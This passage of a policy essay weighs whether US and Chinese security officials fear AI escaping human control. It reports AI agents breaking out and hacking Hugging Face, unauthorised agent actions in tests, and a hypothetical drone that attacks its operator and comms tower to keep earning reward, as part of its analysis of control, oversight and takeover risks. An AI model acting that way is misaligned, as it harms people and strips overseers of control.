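| Spying and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies; careless Chinese users | Outsiders can take over an AI agent |
| Unequal development | Countries that restrict technology exports | None |
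| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, outdated laws | Nobody is clearly responsible for automatic decisions |
| Warfare | Militaries that use AI better than their rivals | None |

The second danger is misuse, though it is the easiest to mistake for loss of control. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and describes a new stage in which AI fights AI, but in his account a country or organisation has the ability and uses it. The third danger includes OpenClaw, the agent program that Chinese users nicknamed "lobster". Chen worries that someone could remotely take over its permissions on a user's device. The user would then lose control to a hacker, but the AI would still be following a person's instructions.

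The fifth danger comes closest to loss of control, because people lose some control in the everyday sense when software makes decisions that nobody can explain or answer for. But Chen is writing here about bias, privacy and gaps in the law, and he doesn't describe a system that resists correction.

Chen could safely have said more. Xi had used *shikong* about AI in a July speech, and two days later Xinhua wrote in a commentary about preventing AI from getting out of control and harming human well-being. On 5 August China News Service ran safety advice under the headline *警惕AI“自作主张”！* (2026) ("Beware of AI 'acting on its own'!"). So political caution is a poor explanation for the gap in Chen's list. More probably he was writing about his ministry's job, which is to catch spies and protect the Party.

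The list is also a better guide to Chen's worries than the rest of the article. In the translation in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), Chen first goes through eight aspects of Xi's statements on AI, as any minister would, whatever his own views.

### How newspapers read him

*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, concludes that Chen views the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Lily Kuo of the New York Times, in an article Infobae carried in Spanish, explicitly contrasts his warning with the American debate about AI escaping human control. Both readings fit the list much better than "runaway AI" does.

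The Los Angeles Times may have meant only that capabilities were growing very fast, which Chen does say. But the same article describes OpenAI's agents going rogue and companies afraid of machines "beyond human control", so most readers would assume that Chen shared that fear.

Kyle Chan of Brookings spoke to both newspapers. Asked about Chen's political worries, he told The New York Times that officials feared something like a deepfake of Xi making an announcement he had never made. He told the Los Angeles Times that China was growing more concerned about loss of control, citing Xi's July speech and other official texts. A reader who saw only the second article could easily attribute Chan's point to Chen.

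Chen's remedies also fit the narrower reading. According to United Daily News, the first is the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) also lists a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, research on chips and software, and specific laws on developing and using AI. The monitoring platform might eventually detect a system acting outside human direction. Research on chips would do nothing about such a system, but it would help a country worried about American export controls.

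*Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reported that in September 2025 Chen wrote in the same regulator's flagship magazine that foreign efforts to suppress China's cyber industry were the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity. The 2026 article repeats Chen's earlier complaint about countries that monopolise rules. It came out a day after Amodei's essay on slowing down, but Bloomberg found no sign of coordination, and Chen did not mention the American calls for a slowdown.

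### What the American official's claim can support

An unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. If the official was right, we can conclude only that the government privately worries about the dangers listed in the article: hostile propaganda, hacking, leaks, foreign controls, weak laws and losing a military race. The article doesn't list loss of control, so the official's claim is not evidence that the government privately fears it.

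The official may have known more than the newspaper reported. If American intelligence had picked up Chinese leaders discussing an AI that nobody could stop, that would be some of the best evidence available on Beijing. But the newspaper gives no such detail and does not say how the official knew. The official may instead have read a summary of Chen's article and been endorsing the "runaway" version.

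### Security think tanks

Researchers who advise or study the security services discuss loss of control more openly than the services do. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, wrote about 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported after controlled hacking tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The tests caused no known harm, but Dong thought they showed how hard it is to keep increasingly capable systems under control. Dong works at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister who helped set up CnAISDA, founded the center in 2018.

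The nearest American match is RAND, which does much of its research for the Pentagon. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, lists "artificial entities with agency" as one of the five problems, meaning AI that acts on its own in ways people may be unable to control. The other four are decisive new weapons, shifts in national power, help for amateurs who want weapons of mass destruction, and general instability.

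Security specialists in both countries have listed loss of control among the risks of AI, but neither Dong nor RAND speaks for a government. A university centre that talks regularly to foreigners has reasons to take up subjects they care about, while RAND has a professional interest in problems that might need more research. These texts show that the idea is available to officials who want it, but they are much weaker evidence of how many officials do.

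### What officers usually mean

When officers talk about losing control of AI, they usually mean something more ordinary than a machine with its own aims. They may mean an unreliable weapon. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members after its system misclassified the aircraft as a missile. They may also mean that an AI program picks the wrong target from a blurred image and a tired analyst approves it, or that automated systems on two sides react to each other so quickly that a small clash grows before any commander understands it.

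These accidents can kill many people, and the last could start a war. But soldiers could still switch off the Patriot after it fired. An officer who worries about escalation may never have thought about a machine that nobody can stop, so treating remarks about escalation as concern about loss of control would inflate the count in both countries.

One American officer, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, did describe something close to the strict version. At a London conference in May 2023, he spoke of a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked its operator when he refused permission for a strike. Once killing the operator lost it points, the drone instead destroyed the communications tower that carried his orders.

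Newspapers reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such test. The story still shows that a serving officer understood how a badly chosen reward could lead a machine to act against the people supervising it, and thought this plausible enough to warn an audience about, but it isn't evidence of what military AI has done.

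### What Chinese military writers discuss

The best-known study of Chinese officers' doubts about AI is Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts on AI and warfare. The experts thought AI would matter greatly in future wars, but saw obstacles to using it well, such as poor data, weak sensors and networks, vulnerability to cyberattack and inadequate testing. Some also doubted whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat.

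This is useful evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) isn't blindly confident. However, most of these complaints would make a commander want better AI, and few would make him want less powerful AI. The sample is also slanted, because people who publish on military technology can win money and attention by pointing out gaps, and defence scholars publish far more than generals do. The study came out two years before the Hugging Face attack, so it can't show how Chinese officers responded.

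An older idea in Chinese military writing is more relevant. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security described PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds. Past that point, a commander who insisted on approving every action would lose to one who let machines decide. People would give up control voluntarily and gradually because keeping it had become too dangerous. During a war, this could be as hard to reverse as an AI seizing control.

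Chen's sixth danger reflects the same pressure. He writes that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative, and that AI is moving from a supporting role to a key one in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran. Zhu Qichao of China's National University of Defense Technology has a similar emphasis. He begins *AI Empowerment of National Security* with the Party's call to use technology to strengthen national security, and quotes Xi's instruction to "face the gaps squarely".

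In July 2025 the PLA's newspaper also ran a warning about humanoid robots in war. The concern was again malfunction, in this case that faulty machines could kill indiscriminately, and the article called for research into the ethics and law.

Purchases are harder to fake than articles. Another CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, found 343 contracts for AI among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. The army was buying AI for purposes such as intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles and predicting when equipment would need repair. The contracts show that the military wanted to use AI widely, but they don't show how many officers had doubts, since a commander can want to use AI and still worry about it.

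### China's official position on autonomous weapons

In 2018 Chinese diplomats gave the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons a five-part definition of such weapons. The weapon must be lethal, work without human intervention through its whole task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. The lack of any way to stop the weapon and its unexpected evolution are very close to the strict definition of loss of control.

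The definition protected China's freedom to build weapons as well as expressing what looks like strong concern. A weapon had to have all five features to count, and hardly any army would want one that it could never switch off. The diplomats knew how to describe a machine out of control, and they gave up nothing by describing it, because a ban on such weapons would leave almost every useful autonomous weapon legal.

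China's arms control white paper of November 2025 is broader. It asks countries to develop military AI prudently, to keep the relevant weapons under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military superiority. The State Council's information office published it, so it is better evidence of China's negotiating position than of what generals think. The objection to absolute superiority also suits a country that regards the United States as the stronger military power. The passage on human control is about weapons and doesn't cover a company's model that copies itself to other computers, which would matter more in the strict version of the problem.

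### The Pentagon's rules and its 2026 strategy

The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020 add that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

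These are more detailed than anything the PLA has published on the subject, and they would help against a faulty weapon. The 2012 version uses the words "loss of control", but to mean losing control of a system "to unauthorized parties", such as an enemy who hijacks a drone.

The directive also exempts cyber capabilities, so the rules on autonomous weapons would not apply if the Pentagon ran hacking agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face and they broke into the wrong network. Other rules on military cyber operations would apply, but most of them were written with human hackers in mind.

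Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, set a different tone in the AI strategy he issued in January 2026. He told the department to become an "AI-first" force and to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". Misaligned AI is central to worries about loss of control, so the Pentagon acknowledged this risk and chose to accept it.

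This is the clearest statement of priorities from either military. A political appointee wrote it and officers follow orders, so it doesn't show that American officers in general are relaxed about loss of control. The PLA does not publish internal instructions of this kind, so there is no equivalent Chinese text to compare, and Chinese generals may have made the same choice in private.

A dispute the next month was also about reliability, and in it Anthropic was more cautious than the Pentagon's civilian leaders. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose and labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

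American intelligence agencies publish an annual threat assessment, the nearest regular counterpart to Chen's article. In the 2025 edition, they said that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They treated AI mainly as something that rivals would use. On this evidence, the two countries' intelligence services both describe AI as a danger in the other country's hands. American intelligence agencies are not known to have published an assessment of how likely advanced AI is to escape human control.

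### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made the only joint statement by the two countries' leaders on a specific military use of AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. Any joint statement on nuclear weapons was an achievement, because China had suspended separate talks on arms control four months earlier in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

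Neither side gave up much by making the statement. No government was known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war, and the United States already had a policy against it. The statement does not define human control or provide for inspections or penalties, and it does not bind Russia or any other nuclear power.

The Lima statement is also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Under the Lima statement, a president could make the final choice, as promised, but base it on a false warning from an AI system. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. An officer who had learned to trust an AI's warnings, and had only minutes to check one, might not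 recognise a false alarm.

The Pentagon believes that China is building the means to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming ones land. If so, the information reaching China's leaders will matter more than it did when they planned to absorb a first strike. The Lima statement also leaves out conventional weapons, cyberattacks on command systems and every AI system outside the armed forces, including one that escaped from a company's computers.

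Later attempts to agree on more had little success. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed. As with the presidents, the gap between the two countries closed because the United States changed its position.

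### What secrecy may hide

Secrecy probably makes both services look less worried about loss of control than they are. A general who doubted whether he could stop his own AI systems would not want an enemy to know, and he would not want to announce an accident either. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken out until their victim alerted it. If a military AI agent caused similar trouble on a classified network, everyone who knew about it would have a duty to keep it secret.

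The bias doesn't apply to every danger. Security services gain money and authority by describing foreign threats, so they have good reason to publicise deepfakes, spying and hacking. Hostile uses of AI could therefore fill most of Chen's list even if he privately worried about AI that obeyed nobody. But that isn't a reason to assume hidden alarm. Secret files might equally show that generals in both countries have hardly considered loss of control.

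The PLA is also more secretive than the US military. American journalists, courts and legislators make some military documents public, while outsiders learn about the PLA mostly from journals, speeches and purchase notices. A researcher counting public statements would therefore find more concern, and more recklessness, on the American side even if the two militaries thought alike.

The next substantial evidence is likely to come from Washington. In its defence policy law for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on the most advanced AI, including systems that might match people across most tasks. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027. Its contents might show that officers were worried, but the fact that it exists doesn't, because Congress asked for it.

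## Whose concern decides which outcome?

A general's private doubts about AI matter much more for some decisions than for others. OpenAI did not need a military officer's permission to shelve a model in September. A president who wanted to threaten a rival's data centre would need officers to plan the attack and spies to find out what was inside. So before asking whether Washington or Beijing is more worried, it helps to pick an outcome and work out who can start it, block it, or undermine it by agreeing to it and then doing nothing.

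| Outcome | US: who can start it | US: who can block or undermine it | China: who can start it | China: who can block or undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing a training run | The company's chief | Investors; rivals that carry on | The company's chief; Xi | Investors; rivals that carry on; ministries that want growth |
| Passing a binding domestic rule | Members of Congress; state legislators | The president; a Senate minority; courts | Xi and the Politburo; ministries, for narrower rules | Other ministries that comment on the draft; officials who enforce it loosely |
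| Signing a bilateral agreement | The president | Congress; the Pentagon; intelligence agencies | Xi | The military and security services, if they persuade Xi or withhold information |
| Using an incident hotline | The company that notices the accident; officials at the American end | A company or agency that keeps the accident secret | The company that notices the accident; officials at the Chinese end | A company or agency that keeps the accident secret; superiors who refuse permission to call |
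| Threatening force or sabotage | The president | Commanders and spies, through their advice; Congress, weakly | Xi | Commanders and spies, through their advice |

The heads of AI companies have the most direct control over training. The US government has more power over which models reach the public. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic responded by taking a model off the market, as MacCarthy and Schonander describe in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In China, the Cyberspace Administration decides whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public. Neither of these powers clearly covers a model still in training, though few Chinese companies would refuse a direct request from Xi.

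One company can slow its own training run without asking anyone else, but slowing all the leading companies is much harder because the least worried one can carry on and overtake the others.

The hotline depends on lower-ranking people than the other four outcomes do. Someone at a company has to notice that its agents have escaped and tell the government, and then an official with permission to call the other country has to be on duty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip controls out of it. Almost two months later, public statements still did not specify what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

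People in both countries also have reasons not to call. An American company that admits to an accident may attract investigators, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A Chinese official may not dare to call without approval from superiors. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even great concern about loss of control from both Trump and Xi would make little difference if nobody called or answered.

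Concern is most dangerous when it leads to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through AI. They describe methods ranging from secret cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. The American president would make the decision in the US, and Xi, who chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces, would make it in China. A few members of Congress might hear of a secret operation in advance, but they couldn't veto it.

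Spies' beliefs about the rival's project would matter a great deal, because a leader can't threaten a project he doesn't know about. Fear of loss of control would make a threat more likely, so it could push the two countries towards conflict as well as cooperation. A leader might also order sabotage because he expects the rival to build a very powerful system and keep perfect control of it.

### Why an average can mislead

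Averaging a sample can give the wrong answer even if the sample avoids the composition effect. Suppose a leader, a ministry and the military must all consent before Country A can accept a limit on AI, and they score 70, 55 and 20 out of 100 for concern about loss of control. Suppose also that each possible measure imposes a burden, measured on the same scale, and that a body accepts a measure only if the burden is no higher than its own concern.

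Country A can't accept a measure with a burden above 20, because its military would refuse it. The least concerned veto holder, meaning a body that can block a decision by refusing, sets the limit. The three scores average about 48, so relying on the average would wrongly suggest that a measure with a burden of 40 is acceptable.

| Invented scores | Leader | Ministry | Military | Average | Highest cost all three accept |
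|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70 | 55 | 20 | 48 | 20 |
| Country B | 30 | 45 | 40 | 38 | 30 |
| Country A after its leader hears an alarming briefing | 100 | 55 | 20 | 58 | 20 |
| Country A after its military has an accident | 70 | 55 | 40 | 55 | 40 |

Country A is ten points more worried on average, but Country B would accept more demanding measures. If they negotiated, they could not reach an agreement with a burden above 20. The accident raises Country A's average concern by less than seven points, compared with ten for the alarming briefing, but it doubles the burden Country A can accept, which the briefing leaves unchanged. An observer trying to tell whether Country A is becoming readier for an agreement should therefore watch its military, even if the leader makes all the public statements.

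This rule applies only where everyone must consent. Where one actor can go ahead alone, as when a company pauses its own work, the most worried actor matters more. Veto holders also have motives besides concern. A ministry might trade its consent for a bigger budget, and a general terrified of runaway AI might still refuse an agreement because he expects the other side to cheat.

### Three theories of who decides

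Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with each other and, at home, with the people whose approval they need. Putnam defines a country's "win-set" as the range of deals that those people would approve, and two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap. In the example, Country A's win-set covers measures that cost up to 20 and Country B's covers those that cost up to 30. Putnam counts as approval both a vote in parliament and the cooperation of agencies that a government needs to carry out the deal, so his theory can apply to China as well as the United States.

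Putnam adds that a small win-set can help a negotiator, because he can demand concessions by saying that his own side would reject a less favorable deal. A Chinese diplomat might therefore exaggerate how stubborn China's generals are, and Bessent might do the same with Congress. Negotiators' claims about hardliners at home are therefore poor evidence of what the hardliners think.

The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests shows how a reluctant body can shape a deal. President Kennedy wanted to ban all tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, so the treaty left underground tests legal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, then made their support conditional on an active programme of underground testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and both countries went on testing for more than 25 years.

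In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Graham Allison argued that government decisions often come out of bargaining between officials who each see a problem from their own department's position. He also argued that organisations follow their routines even when these defeat the leader's purpose. Soviet leaders wanted to hide their missiles in Cuba, but the crews built the launch sites in the standard pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise the sites in photographs.

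Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found a similar problem in China when they studied decisions about oil, electricity and dams for *Policy Making in China* (1988). Authority was so fragmented that a major project needed the active cooperation of many agencies. Ministries of equal rank could not give each other orders, so they had to bargain, often for years. Mao Zedong approved the Three Gorges Dam in principle in 1958, yet officials were still arguing about it when the book came out thirty years later. Shortage of money also delayed the dam, but a leader's approval was not enough to get it built.

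### When scientists' beliefs became policy

The history of nuclear arms control shows when worried scientists changed policy and when they did not. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) follows a group of American scientists and strategists who, around 1960, developed the idea that countries could remain enemies and still make nuclear war less likely by limiting certain weapons. Kennedy brought some of them into government, including Jerome Wiesner as his science adviser. Members of the group also explained the idea to Soviet scientists at private conferences.

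Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin angrily rejected the argument on the grounds that defences protect people. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited them. Adler gives the scientists a good deal of the credit, but the Soviet Union also had reason to fear that America would build better defences. The scientists' ideas probably persuaded Soviet leaders partly because they suited Soviet interests.

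Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) shows how much Soviet scientists' influence on nuclear testing depended on the country's leader. In 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians, and the tests went ahead. Mikhail Gorbachev was much more receptive. He stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, and the following year Soviet physicists persuaded him to let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main test site in Kazakhstan to show that outsiders could detect cheating on a test ban. Ronald Reagan continued American tests, and Gorbachev resumed Soviet tests in February 1987.

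Evangelista argues that scientists had more trouble reaching Soviet leaders than American ones, but that a Soviet leader who agreed with them could change policy quickly. American scientists could easily reach politicians and the press, but then had to win over many more people. The contrast between Zheng Nanning briefing the Politburo and Geoffrey Hinton briefing members of Congress fits this pattern fairly well.

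The precedent is also a reason to be cautious about counting briefings. Sakharov had access to Khrushchev and failed to persuade him. Gorbachev already wanted to reduce military spending, so his scientists' advice fitted his plans. If Zheng told Xi that AI might escape human control, Xi would be most likely to act where the remedy also served something he already wanted, such as tighter supervision of technology companies.

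### Does anyone in China matter except Xi?

Someone who follows Chinese politics might object that Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account is out of date. Several senior leaders shared power in the 1980s, but Xi has since abolished the limit on presidential terms, purged generals and filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies. No ministry can veto his decisions. If so, Xi's is the only Chinese score that matters, and there is no point in comparing the other groups.

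The objection is mostly right about starting and stopping things. If Xi wanted an agreement with Trump, China's generals would probably not block it openly. In the invented example, a leader who could overrule everyone would raise Country A's limit from 20 to 70.

But Xi's approval of a measure doesn't guarantee that it will be carried out. He can't personally write a technical standard, test a model or check a data centre. Specialised agencies draft the text he approves and carry it out, and each can interpret it to suit its own job. For example, Xi called in July for measures to prevent loss of control, and in September his minister of state security wrote about hostile foreigners, spying and leaks. If the military cares little about loss of control, Country A might formally accept a measure that costs 70 but carry out only 20 of it.

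China's content rules are an example, although they don't concern loss of control. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed that AI companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final rules, which six other agencies also signed that July, required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Companies and scholars had criticised the draft too, so the other agencies may not have been responsible for the change.

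The purchase of American chips is another example. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Washington had allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but Beijing delayed the purchases while officials argued about dependence on American technology. Security hawks opposed the purchases, which the companies wanted. This is fairly good evidence that the argument between agencies mattered, though Xi may have been undecided or agreed with the hawks.

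Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that Xi deliberately divides AI policy among several senior leaders who check one another. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, has influence over the Cyberspace Administration, while Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology. The foreign ministry, which meets with the Americans, lacks the rank and technical staff to direct either leader's part of AI policy. CnAISDA, the association that Andrew Yao and Xue Lan help lead, does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

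The Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand advanced models lack the power to make rules and those with that power can't evaluate the models. When leaders endorse talks without capable agencies behind them, they get "a channel rather than a process", meaning that officials have a line to call but nobody has both the knowledge and the authority to decide what should happen next. The agreements reached since then fit this description well, because the two governments created a hotline before agreeing on what counts as an incident.

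So Xi's concern matters more than that of any other Chinese leader or group, and it is the best guide to whether China will sign an agreement. But it is not a complete guide to what China will do. The views of regulators and company chiefs matter more than the objection implies in determining whether a Chinese laboratory would stop a dangerous project or report an accident.

### How much can an American president decide?

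The same questions apply in Washington, where Trump has also concentrated power over AI and can dismiss officials who disagree with him. The Commerce Department's testing centre has more knowledge of advanced models than any other American body, but it was easy for the president's staff to silence. According to the Asia Society, the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for a while.

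Trump's June order on frontier models has the same weakness as many of Xi's instructions, because it leaves the details to agencies competing for control. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, mostly to assess how well the model can hack. The White House's cyber office and the National Security Agency both want a leading role. The Energy Department has spent several years running secret tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, but nobody has put it in charge of the wider subject. Officials who test mainly for hacking ability could miss a model that hides its behaviour from its developer.

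The clearest example of the problem is the November understanding that people should take part in military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The Pentagon would have to write those limits for American forces, and it says in its own strategy that moving too slowly is worse than "imperfect alignment". Trump's promise will probably restrict American forces only as much as the Pentagon's rules do, so the Pentagon, the less worried body, could again decide the outcome.

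An American president also faces checks that Xi does not. Congress can refuse to pass a law or spend money, courts can block an order, and a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, quoted in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), thought that Congress could complicate China policy through hearings and investigations after the midterm elections, but that Trump's preferences would still carry a lot of weight. That is a reasonable estimate for the next two years. After that, a new president could drop the arrangement, and there is a precedent in the Geneva channel, which ended when Biden left office.

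Trump does not always use his power over his officials. In Shenzhen he told Xi that "we'll never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump sat beside Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the latest chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump may have approved of both the friendship and the restrictions, but a Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would have good reason to watch the departments as well as the president.

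### From fear to negotiation

Daniel Remler pointed out that fear of losing control of AI does not have to lead to negotiation. To want an agreement, China's leaders would also have to think that the danger comes partly from abroad, that an agreement would reduce it and that the Americans would keep their word. If they doubted any of these, they might settle for stricter rules at home.

Fear can also be a reason to develop AI faster. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told an audience in September, "You cannot do safety from second place," the Los Angeles Times reports. Bessent said the same month that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Either could become both more worried about loss of control and less willing to slow down.

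*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, makes the best case against Remler. The Party's main interest is staying in power, and an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten that. The Center thinks China's leaders probably trust their own laboratories and worry more about an American company that rushes out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. Chinese regulators can't supervise that company, so Beijing has a selfish reason to ask Washington what it is doing, even if neither government trusts the other.

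This answers part of Remler's argument. Strict rules at home would not protect China from an American accident, or America from a Chinese one. But the Center offers little evidence that the Party sees the danger this way, and its argument better explains why China would want information than why it would accept limits. China could join a hotline to learn about American accidents and still build its own models as fast as before.

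Later events are consistent with both views. Before the September talks, the Center had proposed a hotline (an "AI red phone"), a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing development, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. Trump and Xi agreed on the hotline and a continuing dialogue, which are the easiest parts to accept, but not on the definition of a threat. Remler could say that neither side had given anything up. The Center could reply that governments have to start talking before they can agree on anything harder.

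China would provide stronger evidence against Remler if it reported an accident at one of its own laboratories, or accepted a limit on a model it wanted to release. In either case, Beijing would give something up and the Americans would benefit. A request for American information, or for fewer chip controls, would not count, because China would want those things even if it had no fear of AI.

The two countries can still cooperate usefully without a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend regular meetings where technical experts share methods for testing models and reducing risks, and each government then acts for its own reasons. They point out that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this way because each side already wanted to keep people in charge of those weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues for practical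 cooperation alongside competition. Neither government would have to persuade its most reluctant agencies, since it would adopt only what they already accepted. For the same reason, these exchanges would probably not slow a training run that either country thought it needed to keep up with the other.
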